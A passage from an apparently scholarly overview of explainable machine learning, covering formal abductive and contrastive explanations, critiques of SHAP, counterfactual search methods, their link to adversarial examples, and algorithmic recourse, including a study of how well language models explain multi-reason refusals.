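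Smallest explanations are easier to find for some models. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) designed a language in which users can specify the kind of explanation they want. They prove that for decision trees and certain logical circuits, finding a smallest AXp takes only a polynomial number of solver calls. Neural additive models process each feature with a separate small network and add up the results. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the number of calls needed to find a smallest explanation of the basic kind for these models grows only in proportion to the number of features.

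The networks in the 2018 experiments had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On datasets with 9 to 32 features, the program usually found an AXp in less than a second, but the explanations were long. On one dataset, they kept an average of 20 of the 25 features. For networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, finding an AXp took about 53 seconds, and the AXp kept roughly 500 of the 784 pixels. The program did not find a smallest AXp for any digit within an hour.

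Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *FAME* that exact solvers still do not scale to large networks. Their method calculates an upper limit on how far each rival class could overtake the predicted one, as a sum with one term for each freed feature. If the sum for a group of features is at most zero for every rival, no rival can win, and the program can free the whole group at once. This is safe because the sum covers the features' combined effect. The limits are cautious, so the explanation may include features that an exact method would remove.

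This method produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on a standard set of small colour photographs. This is a large advance on networks of 20 neurons, but a ResNet is tiny compared with a trillion-parameter model.

### Weaker guarantees

FAME explanations hold only for images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. This limit makes the problem easier and the explanations shorter. If every image within the limit gets the same label, the AXp is empty because nothing needs to stay fixed, though larger changes could still change the label.

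Another option is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. If we fix only A's lack of a guarantor and treat all kinds of applicant as equally common, the lender refuses three out of four. {guarantor} is then an explanation at the 75 per cent level. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies such explanations. They are shorter, but fixing more features can lower the probability of the prediction. If we also fix A's steady income, the probability of refusal falls to 50 per cent. Deleting features in a single pass may therefore not produce a minimal set.

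The definition of an AXp also requires the guarantee to cover inputs that could never occur. Several researchers have added constraints, some of them learned from data, to exclude impossible inputs. Suppose everyone with a steady income and a clean record can find a guarantor. Then anyone without a guarantor lacks a steady income or a clean record, so A's lack of a guarantor alone guarantees her refusal. But if this assumption is wrong about even one person, the lender may approve someone the explanation implies it would refuse.

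Another method is to check the guarantee against only a sample of inputs, as Létoffé and colleagues do for complex models. This is fast and doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the guarantee may fail for inputs outside the sample.

### Many explanations for one output

Showing someone a single AXp can mislead them when there are others. If B learns only of {record, guarantor}, he may not realise that a clean record alone would not get him approved. Showing him both AXps solves the problem, but a prediction about an image can have thousands.

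*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) summarises a prediction's abductive explanations (AXps) with formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of those AXps that contain it. B's lack of a guarantor scores 1, and his income and record score 0.5 each. For A, the record and guarantor each score 1, and the income scores 0.

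Their paper applies this to finite automata, simple machines that read a word one letter at a time and accept or reject it. One automaton accepts every five-letter word whose third letter is "b", so the third letter alone is an AXp for its acceptance of "bbbbb". Someone tracing its steps would probably say it accepted the word because of the first two letters, since it reaches an accepting state after reading them.

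The scores that Cuartas Granada and colleagues call unbiased don't depend on the order in which features are deleted, but they still reflect a choice to give every AXp the same weight, whether it has two features or twenty.

### The case against Shapley scores

The most popular way to score features is SHAP, a tool Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the players are features, and a group's winnings are the model's average output when the features in that group keep their current values.

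Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's scores can be seriously misleading even when the calculation is exact. One of their examples has two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the instance) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Feature 1 guarantees the output by itself, so changing feature 2 alone makes no difference. {feature 1} is the only AXp and the only CXp. For the SHAP scores, the output averages 0.75 over all four rows and 1.25 when feature 2 is 1, and it is always 1 when feature 1 is 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it joins first and −0.25 if it joins second, so its score is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 0.25.

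The same thing can happen in models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

Létoffé and colleagues quote the defence that SHAP has proved effective in practice and contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that SHAP's popularity cannot show that it is rigorous. Other researchers recommend having experts check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models.

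A better defence is that SHAP measures something different. It gives A's steady income a score of about +0.08, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0. Létoffé and colleagues would call this misleading, because her income is irrelevant to her refusal. But the lender approves applicants with a steady income more often than others, and a score based on averages reflects this. The zero in the example with two features is harder to defend, because it arises only from two effects cancelling out, and someone who saw it would probably conclude that changing feature 1 would do nothing.

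Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but giving a group of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. Irrelevant features then always score zero. B's lack of a guarantor scores 2/3, four times as much as his income or his record, which score 1/6 each. Under formal feature attribution, the lack of a guarantor scores only twice as much as each of the other two. People who agree on the AXps can therefore still disagree about how much each feature matters.

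They compared the feature rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They report essentially no correlation, but the average agreement varied widely, from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on handwritten digits. The 2020 paper, which shares an author with this one, had reported a strong correlation between CXps and SHAP's explanations. Disagreement with nuSHAP counts against SHAP only if one accepts that a feature's importance depends on its part in guaranteeing the output.

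### From pixels to concepts

An abductive explanation (AXp) made of 500 pixels is hard to use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) replaces pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". A concept-based AXp is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the others are erased. A concept-based contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

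The program finds the concepts with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Averaging the representations of several captions about harbours gives a direction for "harbour". A linear map translates between CLIP's space and the internal representations of the classifier under study. To erase a concept, the program removes its direction from an image's representation and runs the rest of the classifier on the result.

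Fully checking that a set of concepts guarantees a prediction would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never switches the classifier from its original prediction to another. They then only need to erase all the other concepts at once and run the classifier once. They report evidence for the assumption, but the guarantee fails in any case where the assumption is false.

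Researchers tested five classifiers on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. They looked for explanations shared by a group of images, such as all the deer that a model classified correctly, instead of explaining single images. A group often had thousands of explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. When the researchers split a group in two at random, the most common explanations in the two halves were usually similar.

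The results depended on how the program erased concepts. Canizales and colleagues compared three erasure methods, and one produced no abductive explanations (AXps) within the search and time limits for the four groups they describe in most detail.

They also used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each group. Most explanations contained relevant concepts, but many also contained irrelevant ones. One common explanation for images of ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Odd concepts like this might show that a classifier relies on accidental patterns in its training data, or they might come from the method. Canizales and colleagues suspect that poor linear maps explain why one type of network had the least plausible explanations. The ship example came from CLIP itself, which needs no such map, so either CLIP associates sausages with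 ships or the direction for "sausage" also captures something else in the images.

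## How is a change that would alter a prediction found?

A contrastive explanation (CXp) lists features that could change an output, but it doesn't give their new values. This hardly matters when every feature is "yes" or "no", because each has only one other value. But an applicant told that a different income could have changed the decision will want to know how much more she would have to earn.

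Suppose a second lender approves an applicant if 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 4, with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 scores 1, so the lender refuses her. She could make up the missing three points by earning 1.5 more or owing 1 less, or by combining smaller changes to both. A program that explains the refusal has to choose among these possibilities.

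### A penalty and a distance

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem, and many later methods build on theirs. To train a model, developers keep the data fixed and adjust the model's weights until its errors are small. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

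Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input and y′ is the desired output, so the first term penalizes missing the target. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the new input and the original one. λ is the weight on the penalty. If λ is small, the total is lowest at an input whose output falls short of the target, so the program increases λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough.

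Suppose that only the applicant's income can change, and that each unit of income adds 0.5 to the distance. With λ = 0.1, the best solution raises her income by 0.875, which gives a score of only 2.75. With λ = 1, the rise is about 1.44 and the score about 3.88. With λ = 10, the rise is about 1.49 and the score about 3.99. As λ grows, the rise approaches the exact answer of 1.5.

For a neural network, the program can use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small changes to the input would reduce the total and makes them. The search can end at a local minimum, where every small change increases the total even though a better solution lies further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result.

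### How the distance decides the answer

The simplest distance adds up the sizes of the changes. By this measure, owing 1 less is closer than earning 1.5 more, so the explanation would mention the applicant's debt. But a change of 1 may be common for incomes and rare for debts. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature varies in the data. To calculate it, one finds the median, works out how far each person's value is from it, and takes the median of those differences. Suppose the deviation is 2 for income and 0.5 for debt.

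| Change | Unscaled distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls by 1 | 1 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Income rises by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 |

The explanation would mention her income instead. Both explanations are true of the same model and applicant, and only the choice of distance measure determines which one she receives.

Minimising the sum of the sizes of the changes also tends to produce sparse explanations, which change few features. If the program instead minimised the sum of the squared changes, the explanation would have the applicant earn 0.46 more and owe 0.69 less, because squaring penalises one large change more than two moderate ones.

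Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, an entrance test. One student had a grade average of 2.7, a test score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, the closest change that gave an average prediction raised the grade average to an impossible 8.4 and the test score to 20.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than test scores, so a huge change in grade average counted as small. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

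The search also returned invalid values for race, such as 0.3 and −1, although the data recorded white students as 0 and black students as 1. Wachter and colleagues had to solve the problem once with each permitted value and keep the closer solution. For both black students in their example, this solution raised their test score and changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

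Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method is equivalent to ranking all the possible changes and returning those at the top if it always returns an answer, changes features only to new values, and succeeds in changing the output. A distance is one way to produce the ranking.

### Several answers at once

If the applicant cannot earn more, an explanation about her debt would be more useful. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals at once. Its objective includes a reward for diversity. For two counterfactuals, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where D is the distance between them. It is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

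DiCE measures distance by averaging the scaled changes over the features. The income answer is 0.375 from the original input, the debt answer is 1 from it, and the two answers are 1.375 from each other. To score a set of answers, Mothilal and colleagues multiply the average distance from the original by 0.5 and subtract the diversity reward. DiCE minimizes this score, so one income answer and one debt answer, which score −0.48, are better than two copies of the income answer, which score 0.19.

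DiCE also uses a penalty for missing the target that disappears once the output is safely past the threshold. A squared penalty pulls the output towards one exact value, such as a 100 per cent probability of approval, even if anything above 50 per cent would do, which makes the changes larger than necessary. After the search, an optional step restores slightly altered numerical features to their original values, as long as the output stays past the threshold.

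In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the prediction, even when the researchers asked for ten at a time. Methods without the diversity reward often returned duplicates or failed. The drawback was that DiCE's counterfactuals were generally further from the original input.

Some counterfactuals were also useless as advice. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman who had finished only high school, one of DiCE's four counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The model does give the other prediction for him, which might help an auditor who suspects bias, but the woman can do little with this information. DiCE lets users hold features such as age and sex fixed.

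### Searching without gradients

Gradient descent doesn't work on decision trees, because most small changes to an input leave a tree's output unchanged. Random search avoids this problem and needs only the model's outputs. Growing Spheres, a random search method that Thibault Laugel and colleagues introduced in 2017, samples inputs in layers further and further from the original until one gets a different output, then undoes any changes that weren't needed. Genetic search repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. CFNOW, described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), finds any change that alters the output and then improves it.

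These methods may miss the closest counterfactual. For ensembles of decision trees, exact methods can find it by expressing the trees as constraints in an optimisation problem. Solvers compute formal abductive explanations (AXps) in a similar way. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) names OCEAN as the leading earlier exact method for tree ensembles.

Amgoud and Cooper show that when the model is a logical formula, one evaluation of the formula is enough to check that a proposed change alters the output. But checking that no smaller change would do so is co-NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

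### Keeping to realistic inputs

The closest input that changes the output may describe someone who could not exist, like the student with the grade average of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as a close one. They expected this to be hardest for images, where changing individual pixels rarely produces another natural picture.

Many later methods use a generative model, which learns what realistic data look like. C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training example into a short code and rebuild the example from it. C-CHVAE searches among the codes instead of the inputs, so the counterfactuals it builds from them tend to resemble the training data. PPCEF uses a model that estimates how probable an input is, and searches for counterfactuals that are both probable and close to the original input.

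*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two methods for images. Van Looveren and Klaise steer the search towards a prototype, a typical example of the target class. For a handwritten 6, the search can remove the lower-left stroke, leaving a recognisable 5. Goyal and colleagues compare the image with one from another class to find the regions that account for the difference in classification.

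Martens and Provost's early method for text classifiers could only delete words. A language model can write a whole alternative text, but the classifier may give it the same label as the original, so someone has to run the classifier to check.

*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) builds this check into a search over tabular data. A language model suggests several edits at a time, the classifier tests each one, and the program uses the results to choose which edits to try to extend. With 30 calls to the language model, the program found more distinct counterfactuals than DiCE, Growing Spheres or C-CHVAE on four datasets. DiCE changed fewer features and took less time. The methods had different computing budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which is most efficient.

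Some methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input. Others, which *CounterFlowNet* (2026) calls amortised, train one model in advance that can produce a counterfactual for any input in a single step. Tabei notes that such a model typically needs retraining whenever the classifier changes.

A realistic counterfactual is usually further from the original input than the closest counterfactual, and its realism is limited by the quality of the generative model. If the training data contain few people like the applicant, a method that favours common inputs may suggest changes that make her more typical but have little to do with her refusal.

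### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, researchers have made a turtle figurine that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Attackers can find such inputs by solving the same optimisation problem as Wachter and colleagues, who called the smallest change that fools an image classifier "a counterfactual by a different name".

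In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derived limits on how far apart the methods' results can be when they are not.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share the same mathematics, yet the first seem to explain a decision and the second seem only to expose a fault. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. "Your income would have to be £65,000" uses a concept that people understand, but a list of altered pixel values does not. They think satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the networks represent internally.

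Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that never makes a mistake. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. For example, the closest input to a handwritten 3 that gets a different label might be a genuine 9.

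He also explains why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but not for loan applications. Images have so many pixels that the training data cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and images from different classes are usually far apart. An input close to the original but with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. Loan applications have fewer features with simpler relationships, and methods for explaining loan decisions often constrain the search to stay near real data.

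Freiesleben's distinction is clear for handwritten digits, because people can look at the altered image and say what it is, but it is harder to apply to loans. If the second lender would approve the applicant with an income of 6.5, nobody can say whether that approval would be a mistake, because the applicant with that income is hypothetical and will never repay or default. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. This looks like an attack, but it is also a true counterfactual, and an engineer would want to know that the model uses the number of pets.

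Freiesleben argues that closeness to the original input matters more for a counterfactual than for an adversarial example. An adversarial example still works if it is slightly further from the original than necessary, but a counterfactual that isn't the closest may include changes that don't affect the prediction. For instance, it might change an applicant's sex as well as her income even though the model doesn't use sex, and she would probably conclude that her sex had counted against her.

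### Guarantees that cover more than one input

The methods described so far each return a single input. If the second lender's applicant learns that she would be approved with an income of 6.5, she doesn't learn whether she would still be approved if her debt also changed. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation that cover more than one input.

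A closest-world explanation follows Stalnaker and Lewis, and includes every input that changes the output while altering as few features as possible. Applicant A, whom the first lender refused, has a steady income but neither a clean repayment record nor a guarantor. Either one would get her approved, so the explanation is "if you had had a clean record or a guarantor". This is complete, but it omits that the clean record would help only while she keeps her steady income.

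A conjunctive explanation describes one of these solutions and also states what has to stay the same:

- With a clean record, and provided she keeps her steady income, the lender approves her whether or not she has a guarantor.
- With a guarantor, the lender approves her whatever her income and record.

To find such an explanation, the program first computes a CXp and an input that produces the changed output. For A, this input might be the applicant with a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor. The program then computes an AXp for that input, such as {income, record}. The features in the AXp that the program did not change, in this case income, must stay the same.

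The AXp always contains every changed feature. If it left one out, restoring that feature to its original value would not affect the new output, so the change would have been unnecessary. But a CXp contains no unnecessary changes.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets. They used ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. Closest-world explanations were possible only for the trees. If income can take any value, infinitely many incomes above 6.5 would get the second lender's applicant approved, so no program could list them all. Trees split each feature at a limited number of thresholds, so the program can treat all values between two adjacent thresholds as one.

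Even for trees, the closest-world program did not finish within five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. When it finished, it found a median of 19 closest inputs, and in one case 17,697. It took 52 seconds on average, counting each unfinished run as five minutes. The conjunctive program finished every time, in 2.1 seconds on average.

The researchers also compared conjunctive explanations with three methods that return single inputs. The table gives the share of predictions for which each method found a working counterfactual, the average number of features changed, and the average time taken.

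| Method | Trees: success | Trees: features changed | Trees: seconds | Networks: success | Networks: features changed | Networks: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 100% | 1.97 | 2.1 | 100% | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.31 | 0.48 | 100% | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.51 | 5.5 | 98.3% | 9.84 | 27.6 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 92.2% | 20.6 | 41.1 | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 |

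The conjunctive explanation changed no more features than DiCE's in 87 per cent of cases for trees and 80 per cent for networks. DiCE sometimes changed fewer features, because a CXp has no unnecessary changes but may not be the smallest set that works. For the network trained on a dataset about promoters, a type of DNA sequence, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the conjunctive explanations changed 6.1.

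The poor results for Wachter and colleagues' method need careful interpretation. The method minimises the size of the changes, not their number. The version tested also aimed for a 100 per cent probability of the new class, which probably made the changes larger than necessary.

The experiments also support Freiesleben's worry about unnecessary changes. At least 23 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals for trees, and at least 9 per cent for networks, included a change that was not needed to produce the new output.

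The guarantees were much more useful for trees than for networks. A typical explanation left 58 per cent of the features free to vary for a tree ensemble, but only 17 per cent for a network. In 22 per cent of the network cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only a single input. Choosing a new input further from the boundary between classes raised the share of free features for networks to 22 per cent and reduced the share of cases with no free features to 12 per cent.

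Conjunctive explanations avoid the arbitrary choice of a distance, but the changes they suggest can be larger than necessary. The solver needs only some value that changes the output, so it could suggest an income of 60 to the second lender's applicant instead of 6.5. Ignatiev and colleagues note that an extra optimisation step can make the changes smaller, but that step needs a measure of size.

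### Properties that no method can combine

Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee a different output by including some of the person's present feature values in the explanation. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an explanation that mentions only new values and still guarantees a different output.

A hall light with a switch at each end shows why. The light is on only when one switch is up and the other is down. Suppose both are down, so the light is off. "If the first switch had been up" doesn't guarantee that the light would be on, because the second might have been up too. "If both had been up" doesn't work either, because the light would still be off. A condition that guarantees the light would be on must include one switch up and the other down, so it must include a switch in its present position.

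The same light shows another conflict, between requiring an explanation to consist only of new values and requiring every input with the same output to have the same explanation, which one might want so that the explanation describes the class as a whole. The light is off when both switches are down and when both are up. Only "up" is new in the first case and only "down" in the second, so no explanation could consist only of new values in both cases.

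Amgoud and Cooper define nine desirable properties and identify seven combinations that no explanation method can satisfy. Some conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, an informative explanation can't contain only values already present in the input and also only new ones. They prove that each remaining combination can be satisfied by some method, except in a few cases where one property implies another.

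These proofs mean, for example, that a bank that wants to give every refused applicant an explanation mentioning only new values has to accept that the explanation may stop being true if other features change. Sparsity, closeness and plausibility are not among the nine properties. They are matters of degree, and researchers have to study conflicts between them by experiment.

### Comparing methods on the same data

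In July 2026, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues benchmarked 14 methods on 18 datasets in *CEL*. Earlier studies had used different data, models and definitions of success, so it was often unclear whether a new method was better or its test was just easier. Furman and colleagues tested every method on the same data and the same trained models. They measured how often each method changed the prediction, how far the new input was from the original, how many features differed and how plausible the new input was.

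No method was best on every measure. Among those that explain individual predictions, CADEX, adapted from research on adversarial examples, gave the counterfactuals closest to the original input, and DiCE changed the fewest features. Both tended to produce less plausible inputs. PPCEF and C-CHVAE changed the prediction almost every time and gave plausible results, but their counterfactuals were further from the original input than CADEX's. The slowest method, CEGP, took 474 seconds on average, compared with 12 for C-CHVAE.

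Some methods look for a change that would work for many people at once. AReS, which seeks fixed rules for a whole population, succeeded for only 17 per cent of cases in a census dataset. GLANCE, which can divide people into groups and find changes for each, succeeded far more often, but it may give unrealistic suggestions to people who are unlike the rest of their group.

The plausibility results may favour PPCEF. The benchmark measures plausibility with a normalizing flow, a type of model that estimates how probable an input is, and PPCEF uses the same type of model to search for counterfactuals. Two people also helped to develop both PPCEF and the benchmark. A different measure of plausibility might give a different ranking.

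Running time can also depend on a method's implementation. Furman and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues' method took less than a second, but it averaged 41 seconds for trees and 4 seconds for networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models, and the slower implementation tried five values of λ for every alternative class.

Even very similar methods can return very different counterfactuals for the same input, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). Two banks using different methods on identical models could therefore tell the same applicant to change different things, and either change could alter the model's prediction.

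## When does an explanation show a person how to get a different decision?

A counterfactual explanation can be correct, realistic and close to the original input but still be of no use to the person who receives it. The second lender would approve its applicant if she earned £15,000 more, but she may have no way of earning it. She needs recourse, meaning actions she can take that will turn the refusal into an approval.

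In *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 technical papers and found that most explain what profile would have been approved but not how a person could acquire it.

### Actions, costs and side effects

A program that searches for recourse has to know which features a person can change. Nobody can become younger, and an official can't reasonably tell an applicant for benefits to change her citizenship. Some features, such as a credit score, change only as a result of other changes. If the program holds all of these fixed, it may find no recourse. Learning that there is none saves the applicant wasted effort and shows an auditor that the model gives some people no way to be approved.

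Other changes are possible but harmful. The applicant could pay off £10,000 of debt by selling the car she drives to work, but she could then lose her job.

A search for a counterfactual minimises the distance between two inputs. The survey by Karimi and colleagues instead defines the search for recourse as finding, among the actions open to the person, the action a with the lowest cost(a, x) that changes the model's decision, so that h(xₐ) ≠ h(x). Here h is the model, x is the person's present input, and xₐ is her input after she takes the action and its effects follow. Working out xₐ requires a causal model and the same three steps that gave Joe's exam score.

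The second lender's applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 3 (in tens of thousands of pounds), and needs 2 × income − 3 × debt to reach 4. Suppose she can earn more only by retraining, and has to borrow £5,000 for fees for every £10,000 she adds to her income.

| Action | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | refuse |
| Earn 1.5 more | 6.5 | 3.75 | 1.75 | refuse |
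| Earn 6 more | 11 | 6 | 4 | approve |
| Pay off 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | approve |

The nearest counterfactual, by the scaled distance in the previous section, was an income of 6.5. If she retrains to reach that income, her new debt cancels most of the benefit and the lender refuses her again. She would have to earn £60,000 more for retraining to work. That action has a size of 3 on the same scale, and paying off the debt has a size of 2, so the smallest action is paying off her debt rather than raising her income. If the fees were £7,000 for every £10,000 of extra income, retraining to earn more would lower her score.

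The calculation requires knowing how the features affect each other. The survey points out that observational data alone cannot establish this, and Tabei notes that a reliable causal model is often unavailable. The effort each change would take is also uncertain. A scale based on how much debts vary in the data does not measure how hard it would be for this applicant to pay off hers.

### A true reason that leaves the applicant refused

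Advice can fail even when the rules are completely known and no feature affects any other. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families with net assets above $100,000, and separately bar those who own a home suitable to live in. Both rules bar this family. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model given the rules and the application in its prompt, explained that the family's assets were over the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

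Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the features it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. The last condition excludes workarounds that change the request. In one computer system, for example, a developer whose new software container breaks the security rules could get past them by submitting it as an update.

Each reason for a refusal is an AXp. By the hitting-set duality, changing a set of features can reverse the decision only if the set includes at least one feature from every reason. An explanation that gives a single reason therefore shows a person how to reverse the decision only if that reason shares a feature with each of the others. Applicant B's two reasons, {income, guarantor} and {record, guarantor}, both contain the guarantor, so either one includes a feature he could change to reverse the refusal. The family's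 reasons, {assets} and {home}, share no feature, so neither alone shows them how to reverse theirs.

Arunkumar V measured how often this happens by turning seven sets of rules into programs small enough to check every possible case. Four control access to computer systems, and the others decide eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that would have given recourse. In the seventh, based on rules for the software site GitHub, the reasons all involved the requester's role, so any one of them was enough. These figures count every combination of features once, so they do not measure how many real applicants are affected.

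The benefit rules also produced many refusals that applicants could not reverse. Among refusals with several reasons, 45 per cent for food assistance, 70 per cent for student aid and 86 per cent for housing offered no recourse when features such as citizenship were held fixed. The right advice in these cases is that no change the applicant can make will help. Arunkumar V did not measure whether language models give this advice.

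### What language models tell refused applicants

Arunkumar V then asked 20 language models to explain refusals from a sample of 420, half of which had several reasons. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Each model answered each prompt it was given five times, which produced 141,750 scored explanations across all the prompts. Another language model listed the features that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95 per cent of these labels matched the program's verdicts.

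With the default prompt, which asks for two to four sentences for an audit log, the five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals that had several reasons. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44 to 97 per cent, and those with 8 to 21 billion in 23 to 70 per cent. Letting four open models reason before they answered raised their rates from between 40 and 77 per cent to between 89 and 99 per cent.

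Even the best models did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

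The bottom row is based on only 34 refusals. Reversing one requires changing 4.5 features on average, so an explanation that omits a single reason is likely to fail. A higher reasoning setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on these refusals from 76 to 93 per cent, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76 to 78.

The usual checks of an explanation do not detect the problem. Arunkumar V measured how often a check would rank an explanation that gives recourse above one that does not, where 0.5 is chance. Checking whether an explanation names a reason that the rules really applied scored 0.93 for refusals with one reason, where the true reason is all the applicant needs, but 0.49 for refusals with several. Explanations that gave one reason in full offered recourse 49 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those that gave none in full and 75 per cent for those that gave two or more.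 An explanation that gives no reason in full can still offer recourse by mentioning one feature from each reason.

Using a language model as a judge helped only when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. When three judges rated the explanations for correctness instead, they rated 84 to 89 per cent as correct or nearly so, and these ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. On the approval question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. It took an exact check to show which judges were reliable.

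The most useful change to the prompt was adding one sentence that asked for every rule that caused the refusal. It helped all 14 open models that started below 90 per cent, and raised Gemma-3-12B from 23 to 84 per cent. The explanations also became longer and usually included more irrelevant facts. Asking small models to address the applicant at whatever length they needed also helped, mostly because they wrote more. Asking them what the person should change made almost no difference. Of the methods Arunkumar V tried on three small models, computing all the reasons and putting them in the prompt worked best, and 95 per cent of the explanations then gave recourse.

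Recourse validity is a generous standard, because an explanation meets it if any change to the cited features would reverse the decision, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar V also tested the advice as written. More than 80 per cent of the answers from three small models proposed a specific change, but following the proposals reversed the decision in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. The figures for commercial models therefore probably overstate how good their advice is. Among 13 models that wrote directly to the applicant, including two commercial ones, the advice worked as written in 8 to 56 per cent of cases.

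### Advice that expires

Unlike the housing rules in the family's case, a lender's model may change while an applicant acts on an explanation. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues survey the ways advice can stop working. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £50,000, and a counterfactual shows that £55,000 would have been enough. By the time the applicant earns that much, the lender may have retrained its model on new data, and the new model may refuse her. Researchers measure this risk by retraining a model and counting how many of its old counterfactuals still work.

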